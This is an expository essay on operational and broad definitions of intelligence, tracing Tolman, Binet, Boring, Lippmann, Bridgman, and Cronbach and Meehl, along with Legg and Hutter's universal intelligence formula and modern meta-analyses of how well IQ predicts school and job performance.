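# Operational and Broad Definitions of Intelligence: What Each Is For and What It Costs

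## What are operational and broad definitions, and what are definitions for?

An operational definition defines a term by the procedure used to measure it. For example, it might define intelligence as a score on a test. A broad definition tries to cover most of what people ordinarily call intelligence, whether or not any test measures it. Psychologists have used both kinds for about a century, and AI researchers now do too. Some critics say operational definitions leave out too much of the mind, and others say broad ones are too vague for research. Another approach is to treat both kinds as tools and ask what each does well.

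Hunger is a simpler example. In the 1930s Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley who studied how rats solve problems, needed to control how hungry his animals were, since a hungrier rat tries harder for food. For his experiments, he defined hunger as the time since last feeding, which anyone with a clock can measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Tolman never denied that hunger is also a feeling. He wanted a quantity related to the feeling that he could hold steady while he studied something else.

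Tolman also proposed a more elaborate procedure, which was to keep a rat from food for a set number of hours and then count how often it would cross an electrified grid to eat. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, objects that the count mixes the rat's need for food with its tolerance of shocks, and that hours without food would do fairly well for anyone who wants a purely empirical definition. The two procedures could rank two rats in opposite orders if the one that had gone longer without food also minded the shocks more.

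Hunger is even harder to define in humans. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner noted in *Cumulative Record* (excerpt reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation) that "I am hungry" can mean that the speaker has not eaten for a long time, has hunger pangs, or finds that a particular food makes their mouth water. Each can replace "I am hungry", but they mean different things. A person with flu may have eaten nothing since yesterday and still not want food. Time since the last meal is a poor measure of that person's hunger, but this is no objection to using it on healthy rats that all live on one feeding schedule.

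### Four kinds of definition

Some definitions describe how people already use a word, such as a dictionary entry or a philosopher's attempt to say what people mean by "know". Such a definition can be mistaken, because a mismatch with existing usage counts as an objection to it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008). If a dictionary defined "hunger" as "hours since the last meal", a flu patient who hasn't eaten all day but doesn't feel hungry would be a counterexample.

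A stipulative definition assigns a meaning by decision, whether or not that meaning matches earlier use. The encyclopedia's example is "raimex", which the entry stipulates to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can then discover a raimex that is not rational, but this follows from the definition alone and gives no information about any creature.

Operational definitions also rest on a decision, but it is a decision about what to measure, and the results can surprise people. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the doctrine its most extreme form in 1927, when he wrote that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations. Psychologists have often meant something weaker. The philosopher Uljana Feest, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reads them as "partially and temporarily" specifying how they use a term, by saying which observable signs they will count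 as evidence of what they are studying. On that reading, Tolman's clock is a provisional measure of hunger, and he could replace it with a better one and still be studying hunger.

A working definition is a meaning an author gives a familiar word for a particular inquiry. In the *Working Definition* chapter of A General Theory of Intelligence, the AI researcher Pei Wang says that authors offer one to prevent misunderstanding and to indicate what they think the word should mean, however people commonly use it. The second reason makes a working definition a proposal, which readers may reject as a bad one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves a purpose better "explication." Wang warns that the demands on a working definition conflict, because a simple and exact wording usually departs from ordinary use, while a wording that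 stays close to ordinary use is often too uncertain to build a theory on.

The kinds overlap. Tolman's definition of hunger is operational, and it is also a stipulation and a working definition.

### How much a definition covers, and whether it says how to measure

Writers on intelligence often confuse two separate questions about a definition. One is how much of what people call intelligence it covers, and the other is whether it explains how to find out how much intelligence something has. The psychologist Edwin Boring answered both in 1923 when he said that intelligence is what the tests test. His definition is narrow, meaning that it confines intelligence to what a stated procedure measures. Most dictionary definitions are broad and give no procedure. If we consider only these two cases, it is easy to assume that broad definitions are always vague.

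It need not. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from a very broad informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", and turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle generate and whose total reward has a limit. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in one environment, μ. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a ten-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a twenty-bit description gives about a millionth. The agent's intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all the environments in E. By this standard,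 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, because the crude program picks up a little reward in almost every environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

Every symbol in the formula has a definite meaning, and its scope is very wide. But nobody can use it to measure anything directly, because no algorithm can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this, and they do not know where a human would rank. They defend their definition by comparing it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, and in practice they check sequences against a finite list of patterns. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could build a sequence that followed a rule but passed every check, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter argue that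 it is better to define the ideal cleanly and keep improving the tests. Their argument is good when people agree on the ideal, which they largely do for randomness but not for intelligence.

Operational definitions can also vary in scope. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, proposes a behaviour-based operational characterisation meant to serve comparative psychology, neuroscience and AI together. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, give both an abstract and an operational definition. The abstract one defines human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal by perceptual and cognitive processes. They judge this not concrete enough to guide anyone building a test, so their operational version replaces the goal with a "novel standardized task with veridical scoring", meaning a task that the examinee has never met, that everyone takes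 under the same instructions, and that examiners mark against agreed right answers. This definition isn't tied to a single test and covers both memory span and puzzles with shapes. But it excludes goals without agreed right answers, such as calming a family quarrel, even though these may be novel.

### Broad definitions of intelligence

The best-known broad definition comes from a statement printed in the *Wall Street Journal* on 13 December 1994, during the angry debate set off that autumn by *The Bell Curve*, a book on intelligence and class in America. Gottfredson drafted the statement, which had 25 points and was signed by 52 professors, and later reprinted it with its history in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*. The statement's first point calls intelligence "a very general mental capability" that involves, for example, reasoning, planning, problem solving, abstract thought, grasping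 complex ideas, and learning fast and from experience. It adds that intelligence is more than book learning or skill at taking tests, and reflects a deeper capacity for "catching on" and working out what to do.

The second point is that intelligence, "so defined", can be measured, and that intelligence tests measure it well. This is an empirical claim that could be false even if we accept the definition. If the first point had defined intelligence as the test score, the second would have been true by definition. The second point also includes the caveat that the tests do not measure creativity, character or personality, and that nobody intends them to.

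It is harder to say how widely the definition was accepted. Gottfredson invited 131 people to sign the statement. By the deadline, 52 had signed, 48 had declined and 31 had not replied. Of the 48 who declined, seven thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, eleven did not know whether it did, and thirty gave other reasons; four disputed the idea of general intelligence. Nobody could revise the text, and a signature covered all 25 points, so the count does not measure support for the definition alone. Psychologists still quote the definition, but Gignac and Szodorai object that it lists examples of mental abilities without saying what makes them all intelligence.

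The same controversy prompted the American Psychological Association to set up a task force, which reported in 1996. Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, in *Intelligence*, write that people differ in their ability to understand complex ideas, adapt to their surroundings, learn from experience, reason, and overcome obstacles by thinking. They add that one person's performance varies with the occasion, the domain and the standard of judgement, and they treat concepts of intelligence as attempts to organize these complex differences. They also note that when two dozen prominent theorists were asked to define intelligence, they gave two dozen somewhat different definitions.

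*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Their own informal definition combines all three.

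The definitions do share a common core, but finding it takes some interpretation. Lewis Terman, who adapted the French intelligence test for American use, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, with no mention of goals or environments. Hans Eysenck gave the word three separate meanings: the biology of the brain, its expression in everyday behaviour, and performance on tests. Legg and Hutter can fit learning and understanding into their formula by treating them as capacities that help an agent succeed. That is reasonable, but a psychologist interested in the capacities themselves would have found a different core. The 70 definitions are also not independent, since many dictionaries copy from one another. Legg and Hutter doubt that any definition is objectively correct, and claim only that some are more concise, precise and general than others.

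### What definitions are for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the standards for a definition depend on its purpose. A commission that defines a border wants precision, a court that defines "person" wants fairness, and a mathematician wants a definition from which much follows. Definitions of intelligence also serve different purposes. Alfred Binet's 1905 test, a set of 30 short tasks, helped to identify children who had trouble learning. Sorting pupils requires a definition that gives teachers a procedure they can apply to every child in the same way. Explaining why some people score higher than others requires a definition that goes beyond the scores, because the scores are what needs explaining.

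A definition used to compare species has to allow for the differences between them. Rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than by their other senses, so a visual test would underrate them. Legg and Hutter point out that if number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, considers existing definitions too centred on humans for an empirical comparison of people with AI, and tries to provide one that suits that purpose. Rules need definitions that officials can apply to awkward cases. David Hitchcock, in a book on definition, gives the example of a labour-force survey, which needs a way to decide whether someone without paid work counts as unemployed. In ordinary conversation, an owner can call a cat clever for hiding at the word "vet" without needing a rule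 for scoring intelligence.

Of the uses of a definition, prediction depends most on numbers. Researchers usually measure how well one set of scores predicts another with the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the prediction is perfect, at 0 the scores don't help to predict each other, and a negative value means that high scores on one measure go with low scores on the other. Neisser and colleagues put the correlation between IQ and school grades at about .50. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, a pupil with an IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above average. With r at .50, the best guess is that the pupil's grades are half a standard deviation above average. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in grades that the scores predict, which here is a quarter. The other three quarters go with other things,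 including persistence and interest in school. A correlation does not show why two measures go together, and computing one requires a number for each person on both measures, so anyone who defines intelligence in order to predict with it will eventually need an operational definition.

A single study may need two definitions. Warne, Golightly and Black (2022), in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, examined whether tests of creative thinking measure something separate from intelligence. They quote the 1994 definition to say what intelligence is, but for the analysis they define it as g, the general factor that psychologists compute from the correlations among mental tests. This factor may cause the scores or only summarize them. They prefer g because it is less ambiguous, but using it narrows what they can conclude. They state that their study can show whether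 the subtests form separate factors, but cannot settle how creativity and intelligence themselves are related.

These cases suggest that a definition of intelligence is good or bad for a purpose, and that we should judge operational and broad definitions alike by how well they serve their purpose. Many definitions plainly fail a given purpose, as offspring counts fail for comparing animal minds, and some would fail almost any purpose. Gignac and Szodorai complain that people commonly define artificial intelligence as the ability of machines to do what normally requires human intelligence, which is circular unless someone has already defined human intelligence. A definition that serves one purpose well can also mislead when people apply its results to another. Tolman's clock could show that one group of rats had gone longer without food, but not that they suffered more.

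A serious rival to this thesis is that scientists discover some definitions instead of choosing them to suit a purpose. Chemists discovered the definition of gold by investigating the metal. If intelligence also had a single hidden nature, scientists might discover its definition too, and a definition that missed that nature would be wrong however useful it proved. The 1994 signatories were confident about the tests but conceded that the brain processes behind intelligence were still little understood, so scientists had not yet made such a discovery. Even for gold, other definitions remained in use after the discovery. Jewellers still sell rings that are one quarter other metals as gold, under a standard that suits the trade.

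## What did psychology gain by defining intelligence as what the tests test?

Intelligence testing began with a practical need in French schools. In 1904 the Ministry of Public Education appointed a commission on the schooling of children whom officials called "abnormal". According to DicoPolHiS, a dictionary of the history of health from Le Mans University, reformers already agreed that these children should be educated but disagreed about where. The physician Bourneville had taught them inside the Bicêtre asylum. The psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon preferred special classes in ordinary state schools. This required a way to decide which children belonged in those classes.

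Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, describes the test's aim as measuring a child's intellectual capacity "in order to know whether he is normal or retarded". He also had a broad idea of intelligence and thought its core was judgment, or "good sense, practical sense, initiative, the faculty of adapting one's self to circumstances". But nobody had to share that idea to use the test, and a teacher could act on the results without a theory of the mind. According to the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *Debunking Intelligence Experts*, Binet built a later version by trying 54 tasks on two hundred Paris schoolchildren and assigning each task to the age at which about 65 percent of the children passed it. A nine-year-old who could manage only the tasks for seven-year-olds had a "mental age" of seven.

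Earlier psychologists had tried to measure intelligence through the senses, but those tests fell out of use when they failed to predict school grades. Kell and Lang (2018), in *The Great Debate*, describe Binet and Simon's test as the first modern one because it served its intended purpose. Lewis Terman then revised it at Stanford with a sample of about 2,300 people and reported each child's mental age as a percentage of actual age, called the intelligence quotient, or IQ. A five-year-old with a mental age of six has an IQ of 120.

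The US army tested about 1.7 million men during the First World War. A committee of psychologists prepared one test, Alpha, for men who could read English and another, Beta, for men who could not. The army wanted about one recruit in twenty for officer training, so the committee set time limits that no more than 5 percent of an average group could meet. About 4½ percent of the men earned an A. Lippmann pointed out that longer limits would have produced more A men, though he thought the method reasonable for an army in a hurry. Two of the psychologists involved, Clarence Yoakum and Robert Yerkes, warned that they had not prepared the test for civilian use.

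### Boring's definition

The best-known operational definition of intelligence comes from Edwin Boring's 1923 article *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. Boring starts from what testers had observed. People differ widely on a test, and they cannot change their scores much by trying again. A second test puts them in roughly the same order. Children improve until they are about fourteen on average, but each child keeps about the same rank.

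From these observations he concludes that psychologists who want to measure intelligence have to begin by defining it as the ability to do well on an intelligence test. He calls this a narrow definition, but defends it as "the only point of departure for a rigorous discussion of the tests". He concedes that the ordinary meaning of the word is much broader and wishes psychologists had picked a more technical term. He thinks it is too late to change the word, but that no harm need follow if people remember its narrow meaning here "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition".

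That last clause distinguishes Boring's view from the extreme doctrine that Bridgman published four years later. Boring used the test score to specify what he meant by intelligence, and expected to learn more about it through correlation. To find out how intelligence relates to skill at a trade, for example, a psychologist gives many people an intelligence test, measures their skill, and compares the two sets of results.

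Boring made a mistake in explaining this method. He took a correlation of "60 percent" to mean that the skill is about 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent some special ability. But the shared variation is the square of the correlation, or 0.36. If we put both measures on a standard scale, the skill equals 0.6 times intelligence plus 0.8 times everything else, because the squares of the two weights must add up to 1. So the skill depends more on everything else than on intelligence. Boring's mistake understates the part that intelligence doesn't explain, even though his article complains that psychologists keep forgetting the special abilities.

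### The positive manifold and g

Boring's claim that the tests have something in common rests on the positive manifold, the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. This holds even for tests that look quite different, such as vocabulary and puzzles with shapes. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that one common factor, g, lies behind these correlations and contributes to every test, though more to some than to others (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024, *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities*). Boring adopted this account, in which each test in a battery draws partly on the common factor and partly on a special ability. When a psychologist adds up the scores, the special abilities are supposed to cancel out.

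An example with three tests shows how psychologists get one number from many. Suppose that vocabulary, number series and shape puzzles all correlate with one another at 0.5:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

We put each test on a scale where its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 1, so the three tests have a total variance of 3. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The three tests are interchangeable here, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3. The variance of the component is then

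$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 \times 0.5) = 2$$

where the six comes from three pairs of tests, each of which counts twice. Two out of three is two thirds, so this one component carries two thirds of the variance.

This means that a single number per person can account for two thirds of the variance in the three sets of scores. That is a useful summary, but one number would account for a third even if the tests were uncorrelated. The share also depends on the number of tests. With ten tests that all correlate at 0.5, the first component accounts for 55 percent. By contrast, a common factor of Spearman's kind, which excludes variance specific to each test, would account for half of the variance in this example.

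The first component can carry two thirds of the variance even when the tests have no common cause. For example, three tests could draw on three unrelated abilities, A, B and C, that vary equally. Vocabulary draws equally on A and B, number series on B and C, and shape puzzles on A and C. Every pair of tests then shares one ability and correlates at exactly 0.5, which is enough to give the first component that share of the variance, although no ability contributes to all three tests. Psychologists still dispute whether the g they compute from real tests is a cause or only an index.

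Most of them now think a single factor is too simple. Breit and colleagues describe the current models as hierarchies, with g at the top and broad abilities such as working memory and processing speed below it. These models still include Spearman's common factor and the special abilities that Boring asked his readers to remember.

### Repeatable and comparable scores

The clearest gain from the narrow definition was a quantity that different researchers could measure in the same way and measure again later. Test scores are also more stable over time than most psychological measurements. Breit and colleagues combined 205 studies that had tested the same people more than once, with 87,408 participants. For people tested at 20 and again five years later, the two scores correlated at .76 on average. In the Scottish Mental Surveys, scores at age 11 correlated at .67 with scores 59 years later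 and at .54 with scores 79 years later.

Scores are much less stable in small children. Breit and colleagues take a stability of .80 as the minimum for decisions about an individual, and find that children's scores can be expected to reach it only after age seven, and then only over short intervals between tests. A school that places a five-year-old by a test score will often have to reconsider the placement.

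Standard tests also put people on a common scale. Terman found that teachers often judged a pupil's intelligence by schoolwork in a given grade and forgot to allow for age. A child who has repeated two years may do excellent work among younger classmates and look brighter than a struggling child who has skipped a year. A score that takes age into account avoids this error. Lippmann, a fierce critic of the tests in the press, accepted that they would probably grade pupils more accurately than the usual school examinations.

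Different tests also ranked people in much the same order. Scores on the army's Alpha and Beta tests correlated at .80, although Beta was for men who could not read English. But a high correlation shows only that tests agree about order. If one test gives everybody a mental age two years lower than another does, the two still correlate perfectly. The army and Stanford tests disagreed in this way about the average adult, and defining intelligence as "what the tests test" provides no rule for deciding which was right.

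### What the scores predict

Terman found a correlation of .45 between IQ and school work as judged by teachers. Later estimates are similar or somewhat higher. Frey and Niileksela (2026), in *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement*, cite an average correlation of .54 with school grades, from 240 studies and over 100,000 people. That figure is corrected for imperfect measurement and for samples in which people differ less than usual. *Does Students' Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship Between Socio-Economic Status* cites a more recent international average of .44 for grades, and .61 to .77 for standardized achievement tests. Grades are probably harder to predict because they also reflect behaviour and how teachers mark.

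The highest correlation that Frey and Niileksela report is .81, between g at age 11 and educational attainment at 16, which means that g accounts for about two thirds of the variation in attainment. But researchers estimated this g from a whole battery of tests to remove measurement error, and one child's score on one test would predict less. The tests also predict grades partly by design, because psychologists had dropped the sensory tests that failed to do so and kept the kind that succeeded.

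Binet's use of the tests has lasted, and Frey and Niileksela describe an estimate of general intelligence as an essential part of diagnosing intellectual disability. The tests' role in identifying specific learning disabilities, such as a particular difficulty with reading, is far more contested. Schools once defined these disabilities by a large gap between a child's IQ and achievement, which was easy to apply but worked badly as the only criterion. *On the usefulness of testing intelligence* (2025) defends testing in clinics and schools if professionals combine the scores with other valid information, using decision rules they set beforehand.

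For over two decades, the standard figure for the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was .51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Paul Sackett and his co-workers re-estimated it in 2022 and got .31. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), explains the difference. At .51, test scores account for 26 percent of the variation in performance, and at .31, about 10 percent.

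The argument is about how to correct for "range restriction". If a firm hires only applicants with high scores, its employees will differ little on the test, and a correlation computed among them will be lower than among all the applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards, by an amount that depends on how much hiring narrowed the range of scores. They learn this mainly from studies that tested applicants before the firm chose among them. But about 80 percent of the studies tested people who already had the job, and the employer had usually chosen them by some means other than the test. Sackett and colleagues argue that hiring narrowed the range only a little in these studies, and that earlier reviewers therefore inflated the result by applying the same large correction to all of them. Where Sackett and colleagues could not estimate the narrowing, they made no correction.

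Several researchers objected. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenges the reasons for leaving studies of current employees uncorrected, and points to settings where the narrowing would be large. The reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), supports correction when researchers have the necessary information, but says settings with large narrowing are uncommon. In *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, Kulikowski (2023) argues that employers who use no test still select for ability by looking at education and holding interviews, and that people drift towards jobs that match their ability. He also objects that the new estimate mixes simple and complex jobs, while the old .51 was for jobs of medium complexity. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*,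 by Cucina and Hayes, traces the dispute to earlier arguments over the General Aptitude Test Battery, the US Employment Service test that supplied much of the data.

These are reasonable objections to .31 as an estimate from the old data, but they give less support to .51 as a guide to hiring today. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) uses only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average correlation was .16 before correction and .22 after. At .22, the scores account for about 5 percent of the variation in performance. We would expect an employee who scores one standard deviation above average on the test to be about a fifth of a standard deviation above average at the job.

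Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, examined 649 correlations from four periods and found a steep drop with and without corrections. At the extremes, the share of variation in performance that scores accounted for fell from 42.3 percent in corrected historical data to 2.6 percent in contemporary data. They attribute the drop to education. Employers now ask for degrees, so the applicants for a given job have already been through years of selection and resemble each other more than they used to. If they are right, the recent figures are low because a test adds little when applicants have similar educations, and they are not evidence that ability matters little to the work.

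The dispute continues, and some of the critics collaborated on *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). Even on the lower estimates, a test can be useful as part of a selection procedure. Sackett and colleagues compared every combination of five common methods, including ability tests, interviews and measures of conscientiousness. Across these combinations, the average correlation with performance was .47 on their revised figures, compared with .51 on the older ones.

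### A nation of fourteen-year-olds

Boring thought the word "intelligence" would do no harm if people remembered its technical meaning. By the time he wrote, many had forgotten it. Terman's scale assumed that scores stop rising at sixteen, so the average adult should have had a mental age of sixteen. When psychologists converted the results of nearly 100,000 white recruits to that scale, the average was about fourteen. Lothrop Stoddard, who was predicting the downfall of civilization, repeated the figure in *The Revolt Against Civilization* as a fact about Americans' intelligence.

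Lippmann answered that the statement was neither accurate nor inaccurate but "nonsense", like saying that the average mile is three quarters of a mile long. A scale of mental age is defined by the average performance at each age, so the average adult cannot fall below the average adult. Arithmetic supports him. If we treat everyone over sixteen as sixteen, a mental age of fourteen gives an IQ of 88, but the average person is supposed to score 100, so the scale was evidently wrong. According to the army's own report, the figure of sixteen came from only 62 people, who were probably not typical. Terman's book elsewhere mentions 400 adults, and Lippmann used this larger number to be fair to Terman.

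"Nonsense" is slightly too strong. If scores stop rising at fourteen, the average adult and the average fourteen-year-old will get the same score, and it is sensible to say so. Boring read the army figure this way, and remarked that nobody objected to Americans being a nation of twenty-year-olds in height. He thought the army had corrected an earlier mistake about when one capacity matures, while skill and knowledge presumably kept growing throughout adult life. Later research complicates this account, since Breit and colleagues report that abilities such as reasoning begin to decline after young adulthood, while knowledge keeps growing into late adulthood.

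The alarm depended on the everyday sense of the words. Very few people would have been frightened to read that "the average recruit scores about as well as the average fourteen-year-old on Terman's scale", but "the average American has the mind of a fourteen-year-old" suggests someone who should not vote or sign a contract. Boring partly blamed his own profession, which had called the score "mental age" and its rise "mental growth", as if the tests measured the whole mind. He also admitted that some psychologists had shared the public's concern. If people who built and used the tests could not keep the technical meaning in mind, a reminder was unlikely to be enough for newspaper readers.

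### How far Boring answers Lippmann

Lippmann did not object to sorting people by their test scores, which can be useful, but he denied that the tests measured intelligence, because nobody had defined it. He compared a test to arranging pebbles from light to heavy by holding two at a time, without scales. The agreement among tests did not impress him, because the tests were all much alike and might favour people who are good at the puzzles in the Sunday paper.

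Boring defined intelligence as what the tests measure, so on his definition it makes no sense to ask whether they really measure it. That settles what the word means, but not Lippmann's other question, whether the children who scored well would do well in life. Boring agreed that such questions need evidence, and in 1922 there was hardly any, because the oldest children in Terman's original group were still in their early twenties. Later evidence supports a strong connection between test scores and school performance, and a weaker one with performance at work. Neither school nor work covers everything Lippmann meant by dealing with life. The tests don't cover it all either, and they leave out much of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

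Boring's definition gives a good answer to the complaint that tests penalize slow but careful people. The tests reward speed, so intelligence in his sense includes speed, and someone who wants to measure care can build another test. But he also compared intelligence to an engine's power and said that slow people have less of it, so they have to climb the hill in low gear. His definition doesn't support this theory of why they are slow. The army had also found competent surgeons who scored low, and Boring inferred, without offering evidence, that they must have become competent relatively late.

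Lippmann's deepest objection was to the belief that the tests reveal a fixed, inherited capacity. Terman had argued that if home life affected IQ, the correlation between IQ and social class should grow stronger as children get older. In his data it fell from .43 at ages five to eight to .29 at ages twelve to fourteen, and he concluded that inborn qualities mattered more. Lippmann replied that older children spend less time at home, so the correlation would also fall if home life mattered. Boring was more cautious than Terman and wrote that the question of inheritance had to wait for more research.

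But Boring also wrote that intelligence is "largely predetermined" at five, on the grounds that children keep their rank as they grow. This does not follow. Lippmann had imagined a boy called Johnny, whose weight is recorded each year as a percentage of the average for his age. If Johnny ate the same way every year, the percentage would barely change, but that would not show that diet has no influence on his weight. Ranks can also stay steady while everyone's scores rise together, as they did over much of the twentieth century. And young children's ranks are less steady than Boring supposed, as the low correlations for preschool children show.

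Boring and Lippmann were both unhappy with the word "intelligence", but Boring kept it, while Lippmann wanted psychologists to drop it and describe the tests as a somewhat more abstract kind of examination. Changing the name would not alter any correlation in the research. Lippmann worried that the existing name could give a child who got a low score "a permanent sense of inferiority". To prevent this, Boring could only hope that people would remember the definition, and the panic over mental age is good evidence that they don't.

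Lippmann also proposed that psychologists write a separate examination for each job, rather than look for one test that would find artillery officers, Methodist ministers and branch managers in the rubber business. The estimates by Sackett and colleagues give him some support a century later. On their figures, the methods that predict performance best are mostly specific to the job: structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same planned questions, at .42; tests of job knowledge at .40; and samples of the work itself at .33, compared with .31 for general ability. But the gap between work samples and general ability is tiny, and critics dispute the figure for general ability. Job-specific tests are also of little use for applicants who will learn the work only after they are hired. A small firm may lack the money or skill to develop a good interview, as Kulikowski points out,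 while a general test is ready to use and suits almost any job.

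## Can a test be wrong if it defines what it measures?

Boring's definition rules out asking whether the tests really measure intelligence, but he expected later research to extend it. Bridgman's doctrine of 1927 was much stricter, and he applied it to every concept in science.

Bridgman studied very high pressures at Harvard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and all the existing gauges broke down. He had to devise new ones, which made him wonder what "pressure" meant where nobody could measure it. Einstein's theory of relativity also troubled him. Physicists had long spoken of distant events happening at the same time, and Einstein showed that this had no fixed meaning until someone specified how to check it. Bridgman thought physicists could avoid more such shocks if they always tied their concepts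 to procedures.

Bridgman's main example was length. We measure a room with a ruler, but nobody can lay rulers to the moon, so astronomers time a light signal there and back. Bridgman wrote that, strictly, two sets of operations give two concepts, and each should have its own name. He let scientists use one name for convenience if both procedures gave the same numbers wherever both would work, but he doubted that this agreement proved they were measuring one thing. He also raised questions about measuring with a ruler. To measure a moving streetcar, someone has to board it with the ruler, and Bridgman asked whether it would matter how they jumped on or what the ruler was made of. He thought only experiments could answer this.

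Bridgman later retreated from this position. In 1938 he admitted that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". At a symposium in 1953 he said that he had created a Frankenstein and hated the word "operationalism". By then psychologists had been using the doctrine for years. Its most aggressive promoter among them was Boring's student S. S. Stevens, and Bridgman had privately dissociated himself from Stevens in 1936.

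### Two objections to the strict view

The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if a procedure defines a concept completely, there is no point in asking whether the procedure is valid. Suppose a publisher prints an intelligence test with a mistake in the answer key, and a child loses a mark for a correct answer. If the test completely defines what it measures, the key is part of the definition, so the child really does have a little less of what the test measures. Any publisher would correct the key, but that makes sense only if the test was supposed to measure something besides its own result.

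Carl Hempel, another philosopher, objected that the strict view would multiply concepts without end. The US army's Alpha and Beta tests were different procedures, so they would measure two intelligences, and every translation, new edition or change in the time limit would add another. Bridgman had a fair answer to part of this objection: people should check whether two procedures agree before using one word for both. Alpha and Beta agreed only roughly. Their correlation was .80, which leaves 36 percent of the variation in one test unexplained by the other.

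Hempel also argued that scientists must be able to revise their procedures as they learn more. Once physicists know that metal rulers expand in heat, they can correct old measurements made on hot days. If the uncorrected procedure were the whole meaning of "length", the correction would introduce a new concept and could not make the old measurements more accurate.

Feest reads psychologists' operational definitions as partial and temporary statements of what they will count as evidence, which avoids both objections. A psychologist can then correct the answer key and still be studying intelligence. But determining whether a change is an improvement requires a standard other than the procedure, and an operational definition alone does not provide one.

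### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for psychologists who use a test to measure an attribute that no single procedure defines. They called such an attribute a construct. Hunger was one of their examples. Someone who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food will not equate it with hours since feeding, because the hours do not measure how much energy the animal has used.

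They illustrated their method with an imaginary test that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone who only wants to predict sweating can stop there. But a psychologist who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as academic ambition, since ambitious students would also mind failing. The psychologist then finds that the scores correlate at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results favor anxiety over ambition as the explanation.

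Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations its "nomological network". Two very different procedures measure the same thing if well-supported theory ties them to the same construct. This answers Hempel's worry about endless concepts, and it also lets the meaning of a construct change with the evidence. In another of their examples, a psychologist finds that scores on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and similarities correlate, and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a puzzle with blocks, explained entirely in mime, turns out to depend on the same factor, so the psychologist has to reconsider that conclusion.

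People can come to trust a test more than the standard they first used to check it. Psychologists originally valued Binet's scale because its results tended to agree with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would look for what was holding back the child's work or misleading the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl thought this change was legitimate, as it was when scientists came to trust thermometers over their sense of touch.

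The danger is that psychologists could explain away every disagreement. Cronbach and Meehl's safeguard was a rule that psychologists must stop claiming a test measures a construct when predictions based on that claim repeatedly fail. In *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, Akbay argues that this safeguard has not worked for intelligence. Psychologists check the tests mainly against school performance, which shaped the tests in the first place, and against factors computed from the same kinds of tests. Scientists escaped a similar circle with thermometers by developing a theory of heat that did not depend on any one instrument. Akbay thinks brain research could help psychologists escape too, but only if they stop judging brain measures by how well they correlate with IQ.

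The problem extends beyond intelligence. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that many researchers use the term "construct validity" but few do the work Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

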